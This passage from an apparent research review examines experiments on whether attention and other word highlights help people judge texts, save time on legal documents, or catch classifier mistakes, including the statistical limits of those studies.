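The one-colour and two-colour displays highlighted the same ten words, and both used darker shades for more important words. Adding the second colour raised accuracy by 12.9 points (p < 0.001). With one colour, participants did no better than with no highlights (p = 0.67).

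This supports the researchers' explanation. The second colour made a difference here almost twice as large as the gap between LIME and attention in the third experiment. Without it, the SVM's words were no more useful than attention's. Accuracy was 57.8% with the SVM's words and 58.2% with attention's, although the tutorials differed slightly. Attention may therefore have done badly even if it picked reasonable words, since even the words from the study's most successful display did not help when shown in one colour.

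The choice of words may still have contributed to the gap between attention and LIME. Lai compared the top words that several methods chose for the same model. On the hotel reviews, the methods' choices overlapped much less for BERT than for simpler models, and the overlap for BERT was closer to that of random selection. Many of the highlighted words therefore probably differed between the attention and LIME conditions. Showing attention in two colours would also require another method, such as gradients, to find the direction of each word's influence, so the display would no longer show attention alone.

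### Understanding the review or copying the model

Two-colour highlights may help people by revealing the model's answer, since participants can follow the dominant colour without learning anything about invented reviews. In the second experiment, adding the label to the two-colour highlights raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, which was not significant. Participants may already have got most of the label's information from the colours.

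If participants were copying the model, they did so inconsistently. Someone who always gave the SVM's answer would have been right on about 86% of the reviews, but participants in the best condition were right on only 74.0%. Of the 320 participants who saw two-colour highlights, 26 (8.1%) did better than the model on their 20 reviews. In the first experiment, where nobody had highlights during the test, only two of 480 participants did better than the model.

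The earlier hotel-review experiment, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, included a group that saw the model's label without highlights, a control the later experiment lacked. One-colour highlights alone improved accuracy only slightly over plain text. The label alone improved it by about 21% relative to the unaided group, and the label with a statement that the machine was about 87% accurate improved it by about 46%. Adding highlights to the label had a similar effect to adding the accuracy statement, so the label with highlights improved accuracy more than the label alone did.

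But the accuracy statement contains no information about the review. It can only make people more willing to accept the machine's answer, and the highlights may have worked in the same way. Suppose a participant agrees with an 87% accurate machine on a share a of the reviews, and is equally likely to agree whether the machine is right or wrong. With two possible labels, the participant is right when agreeing with a correct label or disagreeing with a wrong one:

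accuracy = 0.87 × a + 0.13 × (1 − a) = 0.13 + 0.74 × a

If people agreed with the machine at the rates from that study, 73.4% with random highlights and 78.7% with real ones, their accuracy would rise from 67.3% to 71.2%. More trust alone would produce this gain, even if the real highlights did not help people spot wrong labels. If the machine were right only 40% of the time, the same increase in agreement would lower their accuracy by about one point.

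In the second experiment of the later study, trained participants agreed with the model's correct labels significantly more often than with its wrong ones, which is some evidence that they did not follow it blindly. This doesn't show that the highlights helped them spot the model's mistakes, because anyone whose own judgement is better than chance will tend to agree more with correct labels. The tutorial also gave them no practice in spotting mistakes, since the model had labelled all ten example reviews correctly.

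The test also favoured people who memorised words or followed the model, because the researchers randomly split reviews from one group of Chicago hotels into training and test sets. In reviews of New York hotels, a genuine review might mention "Chicago" to compare the stay with another trip. Lai and colleagues suggest that people might recognise when a rule based on such a word no longer applies, which could make explanations more useful for new kinds of review, but they did not test this.

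### Highlights and written explanations for news

A more recent experiment compared highlights with written explanations, although its highlights did not come from attention. In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (2024), Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues asked 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists to judge eight news items. Participants judged each item before and after seeing a truthfulness rating from a simulated AI system. Two of the eight ratings were deliberately wrong, so the system was 75% accurate.

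Each participant used one of three versions of the system:

- The first gave only the rating, along with basic information about the article.
- The second added a readability score and highlights in two colours. Yellow marked passages that bore on the article's truthfulness, and cyan marked emotional language.
- The third replaced these with a short written explanation of why the article was true or false.

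The researchers chose the highlighted passages by hand, so the second version tests something closer to a good human rationale than to a model's attention. Its colours separated two kinds of evidence, rather than evidence for two labels as in the hotel-review study.

Across all three versions, crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82% after they saw the system's output, while journalists' barely changed, from 88% to 89%. Since a third of the participants saw only the rating, these averages do not isolate the effect of the explanations. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written explanations improved the crowdworkers' performance and brought it close to the journalists'.

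Their published tests provide only indirect support for this, because they compare crowdworkers with journalists within each version. Journalists were significantly more accurate in the version with highlights (p = 0.02), but not in the versions with written explanations (p = 0.32) or the rating alone (p = 0.06). Each version had only eight to ten journalists, so the difference between p = 0.06 and p = 0.02 means little. None of these tests compares the accuracy of crowdworkers who saw highlights with that of crowdworkers who saw only the rating, so they provide no direct evidence that even hand-picked highlights improved people's judgements.

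After each news item, crowdworkers nevertheless scored the version with highlights as significantly more understandable, useful and trustworthy than the rating alone. Schmitt and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Mohseni and colleagues, who did show attention highlights to people reviewing news. The explanations helped users adjust their trust to the system's limitations, but did not improve their performance on the task.

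Written explanations had an advantage in this task because the researchers could base them on summaries from fact-checking websites such as Snopes, so they could contain facts missing from the article. Highlights can only point to words already in the article. Highlighting an invented quotation, for example, may prompt readers to check it, but can't show them that nobody said it. The written explanations also came from people and represented an ideal system, so explanations generated by a model might help less. Schmitt and colleagues also report that crowdworkers relied too heavily on the system when it gave written explanations.

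### Attention that selects evidence

Attention can also help people find information outside the text they are judging. *Open-Domain, Content-based, Multi-modal Fact-checking* (Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz, 2021) presents a model that checks whether a news photograph belongs with its caption. The model searches the web using the photograph to find captions that other sites have used with it, and using the caption to find related photographs.

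Here, attention weights apply to whole pieces of evidence instead of single words. The model scores each retrieved caption by how closely its vector matches the original caption's, then turns the scores into weights as a word-level attention layer does.

The model calculates separate weights for photographs and for the names of people, places and things associated with the image. A display can then show a fact-checker the few items with the largest weights instead of a long list of search results.

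These weights have no sign either, but that matters less than it did for the hotel reviews, where a reader couldn't tell from a blue "Chicago" alone which label it supported. In one of the paper's examples, the evidence with the most attention gives a different location from the caption under investigation, so a reader can compare the two and see why the caption is suspicious.

Abdelnabi and colleagues included a user study on whether the evidence and the model's attention to it help people distinguish true pairs from falsified ones. This kind of study tests whether attention helps people search through evidence. People may benefit because they read a revealing caption they would otherwise have missed, so the benefit would be weak evidence that colouring words helps them judge a text they have already read.

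The evidence with the most attention may also be useful without being the reason for the model's verdict. The model's final step combines the evidence with a direct comparison of the photograph and its caption, and that comparison does not depend on the attention weights. The model could therefore reject a pair because the photograph and caption don't match, even if the top item in the display gives no reason to doubt them.

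## Do attention highlights save time on long documents?

Attention highlights have saved time when people had to find particular facts in a long legal document, but an experiment on deciding legal cases found no demonstrable benefit. The best evidence comes from a study of 206 law students, who finished about 30% sooner with highlights and answered questions with about the same accuracy. A complaint that opens a lawsuit can run to 100 pages, which leaves more time to save than the short film reviews in the experiment by Bhan and colleagues, which people labelled in about 11 seconds each.

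### Highlighting the facts of a case

Most legal decisions in the United States are administrative. Officials rule on licences, immigration and benefits, often with long backlogs. In *Cognitive Assistance for Administrative Adjudication*, Branting, Yeh and colleagues (2017) proposed helping these officials by highlighting the facts that best predict a case's outcome. They expected the highlights to help even when an official disagreed with the model's prediction, because officials have to find the important facts among irrelevant material.

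Their model was a hierarchical attention network. One attention layer weights the words in each sentence and combines them into a sentence vector, and another weights the sentences in each section. The display colours the sentences with the largest weights. In one appeal over veterans' benefits, a single sentence received 74% of the attention and the next received 9%. The first was legally important because it turned an issue that had seemed moot into one the board could grant.

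Branting, Yeh and colleagues also trained the network on disputes over internet domain names, in which a trademark owner asks for the transfer of a name that resembles the trademark. The network predicted 94.4% of the outcomes correctly. About 91% of the disputes ended in a transfer, so always predicting a transfer would have been nearly as accurate. On the veterans' appeals, the network was right 74.7% of the time.

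*Scalable and Explainable Legal Prediction* (Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues, 2021) tested attention highlights on 61 people. The highlights "did not demonstrably improve human decision speed or accuracy".

With 61 people, the study could have missed a useful effect. Suppose half of them worked with highlights and half without. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. For groups of 30 and 31, the smallest difference that meets this standard is:

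(1.96 + 0.84) × square root of (1/30 + 1/31) = 0.72 standard deviations

If people took 20 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, highlights would have had to save about seven minutes for the study to reliably detect the effect. A design in which everyone worked both with and without highlights would be more sensitive and could detect an effect of 2.80 / √61 = 0.36 standard deviations of the difference between each person's two results. These are rough calculations from the number of participants, but they show that the null result does not rule out a moderate benefit.

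The type of text may also matter. Branting, Yeh and colleagues took the facts of the domain-name and veterans' cases from published decisions, whose writers routinely leave out facts irrelevant to the ruling. Highlights could save more time on raw case files, which still contain those facts.

### Checking a summary against its source

Attention highlights did better in a small study at the information company Thomson Reuters. In *Towards Explainable AI*, Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021) tested them on editors, all trained lawyers, who check machine-written summaries of what plaintiffs allege in new lawsuits. In an earlier blind evaluation, editors judged about 75% of the machine's summaries publishable with minor edits, compared with 88% of those written by people. So an editor still has to check each summary against the full document.

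The summaries came from a pointer-generator network, a model that writes one word at a time and can copy words from the source. For each word it writes, the model computes a distribution of attention weights over the source words. Norkute and colleagues averaged these distributions to give each source word a single score. For example, a source word with weights of 0.6, 0 and 0.3 across a three-word summary would score 0.3. They then smoothed the scores over five neighbouring words, rescaled them from 0 to 1, and displayed higher scores in darker blue. An index beside the text shaded each page by its average score.

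For comparison, the study also tested "source highlights", which do not use the model's weights. An algorithm selected the sentences in the document that shared the most two-word sequences with the summary and coloured them all the same blue.

Only two editors took part, both with more than ten years' experience of the editing software. In the first round, both reviewed the same 22 cases, and each editor saw attention highlights on a different 11. The second round, three weeks later, compared source highlights with plain text on 22 new cases. The table gives the median seconds per case.

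| | Attention highlights | Plain text, first round | Source highlights | Plain text, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both editors | 82.9 | 148.0 | 117.9 | 119.5 |
| First editor | 73.3 | 131.7 | 117.0 | 72.2 |
| Second editor | 83.5 | 170.7 | 129.5 | 128.0 |

Attention highlights cut the median time by 44%, and the median saving on individual cases was 37% (p = 0.0018). Source highlights made no significant difference (p = 0.56). Both editors were faster with attention highlights, even though each saw the highlights on different cases and in a different order, so neither an easy batch of cases nor practice alone can explain the saving.

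However, the times were unstable. The first editor's median on plain text fell from 131.7 seconds in the first round to 72.2 in the second, a drop as large as the one with attention highlights. The p-value also reflects variation between 22 cases, so it can't be used to infer how other editors would respond. Norkute and colleagues didn't directly compare the two kinds of highlight on the same cases.

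In interviews, the editors explained why they preferred attention highlights. Source highlights often led them to the right part of the document but not to the detail they needed, and they spent extra time checking whether the one coloured passage was the right one. Attention highlights coloured much more of the text. The darkest words usually matched what was already in the summary, while paler ones sometimes marked details worth adding. Source highlights can't mark missing details this way because the algorithm chooses sentences that resemble the existing summary.

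Norkute and colleagues did not count errors or measure the quality of the edited summaries, so the editors may have saved time partly by checking less. One editor saw no injuries in the highlighted text and felt confident that "if injuries were there they'd been caught by light blue". But the model processed only the first 4,800 tokens of each document, and the display gave all later text a score of zero. Allegations usually come early, so the limit may rarely matter, but a page near the end of a long document could be uncoloured only because the model never processed it.

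### Answering questions about a complaint

In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger experiment with the same model and measured accuracy as well as time. They recruited 206 students from nine US law schools in early 2022. The highlights came from attention weights, calculated and displayed in the same way as in Norkute and colleagues' study.

Each student read three complaints, about racial discrimination at work, fraud in a property company and an attempt to collect a debt. They answered 20 multiple-choice questions about details, such as the state where a company was licensed to do business. For each complaint, they also judged whether the plaintiff should win and explained why. The text stayed on the screen throughout, there was no time limit, and everyone received $20 regardless of their answers.

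The researchers randomly assigned students to one of four groups: plain text, highlights, a one-sentence summary, or both. Students with plain text took 1,338 seconds on average, and those with highlights alone took 941, which is 29.7% less (p = 0.01 in a t-test). The summary alone made no significant difference to the time, probably because one sentence can't contain the answers to detailed questions. Students who received both were slower than those with highlights alone, but the evidence for that difference is weak (p < 0.1).

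Average accuracy was between 85.4% and 87.7% in all four groups. Nielsen and colleagues tested whether the highest and lowest groups were equivalent, meaning that they differed by less than half a standard deviation. The groups were equivalent by this definition, but half a standard deviation here is about seven percentage points, or between one and two questions out of 20, so the highlights could still have reduced accuracy slightly. The highlights had no detectable effect on students' opinions of the plaintiff's case, the length of their explanations or whether they scrolled to the end of the document.

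The conditions favoured the model, because the researchers used only complaints that were short enough for it to process in full and whose machine-written summaries two lawyers had both judged ready for publication. But the people who wrote the questions did not know that highlights existed, so they couldn't have chosen questions to suit the highlights. Nielsen and colleagues registered the study in advance without predicting the direction of any effect, and they label the time comparisons post hoc. Two of the four authors worked at Thomson Reuters, which supplied the model, but ETH Zurich paid for the experiment and a contract guaranteed the researchers' freedom to publish.

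Part of the apparent conflict between the legal studies may be due to chance. With about 50 students per group, this result's p-value of 0.01 corresponds to a difference of roughly half a standard deviation. If highlights had helped the 61 participants in the earlier study by Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues, which had a null result, by the same amount, a comparison of two equal groups would have detected the effect only about half the time.

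### Where the readers spent their time

A reader might save time by jumping to the coloured passages and skipping the rest. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of XAI on Legal Process*, looked for this in the law students' scrolling records, comparing students who had the summary and highlights with students who had only the summary. The software recorded the first and last visible lines every second, and the researchers used these records to calculate the share of total time that each part of the complaint was on screen.

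The highlights did not detectably change these shares in any of the three complaints (p = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4). Students also did not consistently spend longer on the parts with more model attention. Nielsen and colleagues take this as a sign that highlights need not draw lawyers away from the rest of a document.

But students could read much faster and still spend the same share of their time on each part of the document. If highlights cut a student's time on the facts from 200 seconds to 140, and on the legal claims from 100 to 70, the facts still take two-thirds of the total. We also can't tell from the scrolling records whether students read only the blue words, because a screen shows many lines at once. And the comparison left out the students who had highlights without a summary, the group with the clearest time saving.

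The researchers also plotted each student's position in the document against the time elapsed. A student who read from beginning to end at a constant speed would produce a straight line. In the complaint about the property company, positions lay closer to a straight line with highlights than without (p < 0.0001), so students seem to have read it more uniformly. The p-value is less convincing than it looks because each student contributed many data points that depend on one another, but the result held when the researchers left out any single student. They did not fit straight lines for the other two complaints, where the reading patterns were clearly not linear.

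It is still unclear why the highlights saved time. Students with highlights were no more accurate on the questions whose answers were highlighted, and Nielsen and colleagues conclude that the highlights probably did not work simply by supplying answers. But accuracy is a poor test of this because students could keep searching until they found an answer, so a helpful highlight would mainly help them find it sooner. Comparing the time spent on questions with highlighted and unhighlighted answers would be a better test.

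### Less effort without more accuracy

The quality of the highlights affects time and accuracy differently. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* by controlling how many highlights were useful. None came from attention weights. For the first experiment, crowdworkers marked passages to justify their own answers, and two researchers then rated whether each passage would help another person decide correctly.

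The experiment had 1,337 workers and three tasks. Workers decided whether a scientific-paper abstract described a study of people over 60, whether an abstract described technology for online social interaction, or whether an Amazon review was about a book. The texts were far shorter than a legal complaint, with even the longest abstracts under 4,000 characters. Some groups saw plain text, while others saw highlights that were useful in 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the documents.

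Useful highlights saved time on two of the three tasks. For book reviews, the median decision time fell from 15.6 seconds with plain text to 9.5 seconds when all the highlights were useful. For abstracts about technology, workers were also significantly faster with useful highlights than with plain text. For abstracts about older adults, the highlights saved no significant time, perhaps because workers could find phrases such as "aged 60 and older" quickly without them.

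Even the best highlights did not significantly improve accuracy over plain text on any task. Median accuracy was 94% for book reviews and 67% for abstracts about technology, whether workers saw plain text or only useful highlights. But poor highlights could lower accuracy. On the book reviews, workers who saw useful highlights in only a third of the documents were significantly less accurate than those who saw plain text.

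Highlights can save time without being useful. On the abstracts about technology, workers who saw only unhelpful highlights took a median of 18.5 seconds, compared with 32.5 for plain text, but they were significantly less accurate than workers who saw only useful highlights. They may have skipped the coloured passages, or just read less. Ramírez and colleagues think these workers learned to ignore the highlights and look elsewhere, but ignoring them completely should have brought the time back to about 32.5 seconds.

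A second experiment made the work more demanding by using only long abstracts about technology and either putting more on each page or asking workers to complete more pages. About 83% of the highlights were useful. With highlights, median decision time fell by 44% when pages were longer, from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds, and by 34% when there were more pages, from 31.5 to 20.7 seconds. Median accuracy stayed at 67% throughout. With the longer pages, 41% of workers offered the highlighted version took the task, compared with 23% of those offered plain text. The highlights made the work look easier, which may be valuable in itself, but the two groups may therefore have differed in patience or commitment.

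Ramírez and colleagues then replaced the human highlights with passages chosen by two summarization programs and by a version of BERT trained to answer questions. Only 18% to 62% of these highlights were useful, depending on the program and the task. The machine highlights still saved time on the abstracts about technology, but not on the other two tasks, and they did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three. The BERT program always looked for a passage that seemed to answer the question, even when the abstract contained none, so its highlights could make an irrelevant paper look relevant.

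### Finding a passage and weighing a case

Highlights may mainly help people find things, which would explain the difference between the legal studies. An editor checking the sentence "Defendant discriminated against Plaintiff on the basis of his race" knows what to look for and can move on after finding the allegation. Someone deciding a case has to find the relevant facts on both sides and then work out whether together they satisfy the law. Highlights can shorten that search, but they don't help apply the law to the facts.

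In a domain-name dispute, for example, the trademark owner has to prove that the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark, that its holder has no right to it, and that the holder registered and is using it in bad faith. A highlighted sentence doesn't show which of these points it concerns or whether it is enough to prove that point. In *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction*, Branting (2020) calls the attention approach "ineffective for decision support", but the test with 61 people doesn't justify so strong a conclusion. He argues that useful explanations need concepts with a legal or factual meaning. His alternative first predicts factual features from the text, such as "the domain name contains the trademark entirely", and then uses them to predict the decision.

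The two kinds of model also used attention weights differently. The summarization model computed new weights for every word it wrote, so its highlights were tied to the content of the summary the editor was checking. The outcome model used its weights to predict a single label, and the text that best predicts a label may not be the text a lawyer would rely on. The legal expert's disagreement with extracted rationales in the study by Namazov and colleagues suggests that the two can differ.

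Highlights don't always save time when people search for a known fact, though. Source highlights were meant to help editors with the same search as attention highlights, but they saved no time. People can also save time on a classification task if one passage settles the answer, as it often does when they are deciding whether a review is about a book. So the number of facts a person has to combine may matter more than whether the task is called checking or deciding.

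This explanation is plausible but untested, because the legal studies also differed in their models, documents and participants. The law students both looked up details and judged whether the plaintiff should win, but Nielsen and colleagues reported only the total time for the two tasks, and the question of who should win had no correct answer for measuring accuracy. To separate the tasks, researchers could give people the same highlighted cases, ask some to find stated facts and others to predict the court's decision, and compare each group with one that does the same task on plain text.

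## Can people use highlights to catch and correct a model's mistakes?

There is little evidence that word highlights help people catch a model's mistakes, and a convincing highlight may make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. Some models have improved after people told them which parts of the input should matter, but few studies have had real users correct a model's attention over text.

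Suppose a classifier labels the comment "This article is sick, well done" as toxic. A moderator can reject the prediction and leave the comment up. An annotator preparing training data can relabel the comment as harmless for a future model to learn from. A developer can change the model to stop it treating "sick" as an insult. Unlike rejecting a single prediction, changing the model affects all later comments, including ones the original model would have labelled correctly.

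### Overruling a classifier of toxic comments

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tested whether highlights help people reject wrong predictions. To give a subjective question a definite answer, they first asked 108 Mechanical Turk workers whether 96 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages were toxic, with 54 workers judging each comment. Another 480 workers then judged 48 comments each, guessing what share of the 54 had found each comment toxic. They chose from four ranges, from "0 to 25%" to "75 to 100%".

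In the hotel-review experiments, people could improve just by copying an accurate model. Carton and colleagues prevented this by including many comments that their model had gotten wrong. The model's predicted band was correct for 37.5% of the comments, compared with 54.4% for people working without help. Participants could therefore benefit from the model only if they could tell its correct predictions from its wrong ones.

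The highlights came from a "hard attention" model made of two recurrent networks. The first reads the comment and either keeps or drops each word, without assigning weights, and the second predicts toxicity from the kept words alone. This makes the highlights more dependable in one respect, because the second network cannot use a word that is not highlighted. Training rewards accurate predictions and short selections, but it also pushes the first network to keep every toxic word. When the model predicts that a comment is harmless, it usually highlights little or nothing.

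Each participant was in one of six groups. Four groups formed a 2×2 design, with the prediction shown or hidden and the highlights shown or hidden. The other two groups saw the prediction with a different kind of highlight. "Partial" highlights marked only the passage that best supported the prediction on its own. "Keyword" highlights marked words that a simple linear classifier associated with toxicity, regardless of context.

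| What participants saw | Correct band | False negatives | False positives | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.16 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.75 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.87 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 |
| Prediction and partial highlights | 52.6% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.65 |
| Prediction and keyword highlights | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.88 |
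| Model alone | 37.5% | 39.6% | 22.9% | – |

The three percentages in each row add up to about 100%, so a false negative here must mean choosing a band that was too low, and a false positive choosing one that was too high.

Adding highlights to the model's prediction did not improve participants' accuracy, which was 52.5% without highlights and 52.4% with them (p = 0.96). The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Participants agreed with the model 43.2% of the time when they couldn't see its prediction and 53.5% when they could. The increased agreement made them more accurate where the model was right and less accurate where it was wrong. Adding highlights left agreement almost unchanged, at 53.3%.

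The highlights did change the kind of mistakes people made. When people couldn't see the model's prediction, highlights raised false negatives from 27.6% to 35.3% (p = 0.004) and lowered false positives from 17.9% to 13.3% (p = 0.034). Over 48 comments, that is nearly four more underestimates of toxicity and about two fewer overestimates. Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on the highlighted words and overlooked toxic content elsewhere. When people could see the prediction, highlights shifted the errors in the same direction, but not significantly.

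Participants also treated missing highlights as reassuring. When shown highlights, they tended to agree less with predictions that a comment was toxic and more with predictions that it was not. Readers can inspect the coloured words in a comment labelled toxic and decide that they are not so bad, but a comment wrongly labelled harmless often has no coloured words to question. A moderator relying on the highlights could therefore miss the same abuse that the model missed.

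Highlights made people faster but not more accurate, as in the crowdsourcing experiments by Ramírez and colleagues. Seeing the prediction added 1.7 seconds per comment, probably because people had to reconcile it with their own view, and adding highlights removed this delay (p = 0.032).

The highlights may have failed because they point out insults, which most people can find in a short comment without help, but don't show how many others would find the comment toxic. The result may also depend on the display and the model. Carton and colleagues did not test graded colours, and they warned participants that the model was "not entirely reliable". On ordinary comments, the model chose the correct band 86% of the time, so moderators might treat its predictions differently in practice.

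### When highlights helped people reject a prediction

*A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2021) reports a more encouraging result from 200 Mechanical Turk workers. Participants read film summaries that a system had assigned to two or three genres, and decided whether each film belonged to all of them. They used four versions of the system: a plain one, one with confidence values, one with highlighted sentences and one with both. The confidence values and the highlights both helped, but the highlights did more to help people reject wrongly assigned genres. With this help, participants did better than both unaided people and the system alone.

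These highlights did not come from attention weights. Qu and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier for each genre on whole summaries, then applied it to single sentences. If P is the probability that a sentence belongs to the genre, the strength of its colour is:

strength = max(0, P − 0.5) / 0.5

A sentence with a 0.8 probability of horror gets a colour strength of 0.6, and a sentence with a probability below 0.5 gets no colour. Participants clicked on a genre to see only the evidence for that genre. If the darkest sentence under "horror" describes a wedding, the reader has a specific reason to doubt the label. A standard attention highlight cannot separate the evidence by genre.

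The type of mistake may also explain why the results differ. Participants in the film study saw only genres that the system had assigned, so every mistake was a wrongly assigned genre, and they could check the evidence highlighted for it. In the toxicity study, people also had to notice abuse that the model had missed, and the model highlighted little in those comments. Highlights may therefore help people catch false alarms more than missed cases. This explanation is untested, and other differences between the studies could also account for the results, such as the film summaries being longer than the comments.

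### Convincing highlights for wrong answers

A highlight can point to relevant words even when the model's answer is wrong. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, studied this with 136 people. Participants saw a short text, a question and an answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones, without knowing how many were wrong.

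The machine highlights showed scores for a BERT model from two attribution methods, integrated gradients and conservative LRP (a version of LRP adapted to transformers). Pafla and colleagues avoided attention weights because their reliability is disputed. The human highlights came from 40 other people, who had answered questions and marked the words that explained their answers. One comparison group saw only the answer highlighted in the text, and another saw no highlights. Participants believed that all the answers and explanations came from an AI system.

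| Display | Judgements | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 120 | 79.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 120 | 80.8% |
| Conservative LRP | 120 | 72.5% |
| Human highlights | 128 | 71.9% |
| Answer highlighted | 120 | 71.7% |

Participants rated human highlights significantly more helpful than either kind of machine highlight, and on average 1.2 points higher than integrated gradients on a five-point scale. But they made no more correct judgements with human highlights, and the differences in the table were not statistically significant (p = 0.28). They also did not rate human highlights significantly more helpful than highlighting just the answer, so they may have valued human highlights mainly for showing where to look.

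Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment, with only 15 or 16 people per display, was too small to detect modest effects. In addition, the wrong answers in the human condition came from people who had misunderstood the text, while those in the machine conditions came from BERT. Some wrong answers may have been easier to reject than others, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of the highlights.

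Whether the answer was correct made a much larger difference. Across all the displays, including some with written explanations, participants accepted 515 of 544 correct answers (95%) but also 261 of 544 wrong ones (48%). These totals include people who saw no explanation at all, so they don't show that highlights caused the over-reliance.

One of the study's examples shows how a highlight could mislead a reader. The question asked what title Genghis Khan received posthumously. According to the text, he received the title "Khagan" after his death and was also posthumously declared the founder of the Yuan dynasty. BERT answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", and the highlight included the words "posthumously declared". Those words match the question and come right before the model's answer, so a reader who checks only the highlight may accept it. The correct title is in the same sentence but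 outside the highlight.

Pafla and colleagues suggest that people judge a highlight by whether it marks the words they would have marked, and call this "explanation confirmation bias". They noticed it in themselves when they inspected the machine highlights before the experiment. If people expect the answer to come from a certain sentence, a highlight on that sentence may reassure them without prompting them to check the sentence's content.

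Participants who trusted the AI more tended to make fewer correct judgements (correlation of −0.38). Performance was also negatively correlated with satisfaction (−0.25) and perceived helpfulness (−0.26). These correlations are consistent with likeable explanations encouraging over-reliance, but they don't establish that trust caused the mistakes. Participants rated their trust after judging all eight answers, so those who had noticed more errors had good reason to trust the AI less.

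The value of scepticism also depends on how often the model is wrong. Participants accepted 71% of the answers although only half were right, so most would have benefited from being more sceptical. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same scepticism could lead people to reject more good answers than bad ones.

### Highlights that a language model writes

Language models can now write highlights as part of their answers. *HoT* (2025), short for "Highlighted Chain of Thought", prompts the model to repeat the question with tags around the most relevant phrases. The model then writes an explanation that refers back to these phrases and gives its answer. When a display colours the tagged phrases, the result looks much like an attention highlight.

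Attention weights are part of the model's internal calculation, whereas the model generates the tags in *HoT* as output, just like the rest of its answer. A tag shows which facts the model cites, but other words may have influenced the answer, or the model may have cited a fact without using it correctly.

Readers can check written highlights by comparing each cited fact with the question, but the answer may be wrong even when every fact is accurate. Suppose a question says that Anna has 12 apples, gives away 5 on Monday and 3 on Tuesday, and asks how many she has on Monday evening. A model could tag all three numbers accurately but subtract both gifts and answer 4 instead of 7. A reader who only checks that the coloured numbers appear in the question will miss the mistake.

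Experiments on such highlights need to report results for correct and incorrect answers separately. For example, imagine a model that answers 80% of questions correctly. Without highlights, people accept 80% of its correct answers and reject 70% of its wrong ones. With highlights, they accept 90% of the correct answers but reject only 50% of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy is then:

without highlights: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 78%

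with highlights: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%

The highlights would seem to help, even though people would catch far fewer mistakes. The more accurate a model is, the easier it is to miss this kind of over-reliance in an average.

### Labelling documents with attention highlights

People who label training data can use highlights to decide faster, and their labels can then improve the model. *AILA* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2019) presents a labelling system built for this purpose, which uses an attention network to highlight words that a labeller may want to look at. The labeller can also mark words that should receive more attention, to improve later highlights.

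Choi and colleagues compared labelling with and without this module. Participants were significantly more efficient with it, while their accuracy stayed roughly the same. This is direct evidence that attention highlights can be useful in text classification, but participants with the module could both see and correct the highlights, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two features. The results are also averaged over all documents, so they don't show whether people noticed when the model had focused on the wrong words.

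Labelling errors caused by highlights matter because the labels go back into training. If a model ignores "not" in "not good" and highlights only "good", a hurried labeller might mark the review as positive. The model would then learn from a wrong label that its own highlight helped produce. Average accuracy did not change, which suggests that such errors were too rare to lower it, but they could still be concentrated in the cases where the model most needs correction.

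### Correcting the attention itself

Labellers normally tell a model only what the right answer is. Heo, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Cost-effective Interactive Attention Learning with Neural Attention Process*, also let people tell it where to look. Their main experiments used health records instead of text, with the aim of predicting whether a patient would develop a disease within a year. The procedure repeats four steps:

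1. An algorithm selects the patient records and measurements for which a correction is likely to help most.
2. The display shows how much attention the model gives to each selected measurement, such as age or cholesterol.
3. Annotators mark each one as "attend", "not attend" or "I don't know".
4. The system changes its attention in response, while the rest of the model stays fixed.

One way to choose which measurements to show an annotator is to set each one's attention to zero and record how much the prediction changes. If a patient's predicted risk falls from 0.70 to 0.45 when attention to age is set to zero, age gets a score of 0.25 and is worth showing. A measurement that changes the risk by only 0.01 is a lower priority.

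Retraining on a few corrections can make a model fit those cases too closely. To reduce this problem, Heo and colleagues used a second network to summarize all the annotations in a vector, which is an extra input to the part of the model that calculates attention. New annotations change this vector, and therefore the attention, without retraining.

The table gives the results on three diseases as AUCs, the measure Sen and colleagues used for human attention maps. Here, AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who develops the disease than to a randomly chosen patient who does not.

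| Method | Heart failure | Cerebral infarction | Cardiovascular disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention model, no feedback | 0.607 | 0.639 | 0.602 |
| New method, random records | 0.641 | 0.667 | 0.628 |
| Modified AILA, selected records | 0.636 | 0.660 | 0.619 |
| New method, selected records | 0.661 | 0.689 | 0.637 |

The new method did best on all three, and it beat the modified version of AILA at classifying squat postures and predicting house prices. On heart failure, it did as well with 100 annotated examples as with 400 randomly selected ones. Annotators responded faster when the system showed them the most important measurements first.

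Part of the gain over the standard model may come from the new architecture rather than from people's corrections. The comparison between random and selected records is more informative, since both versions used the new architecture and human feedback. It shows that the choice of records matters, but doesn't measure how good the annotators' judgements were. A group with random or deliberately wrong annotations would help separate the effect of useful human knowledge from the effect of further training.

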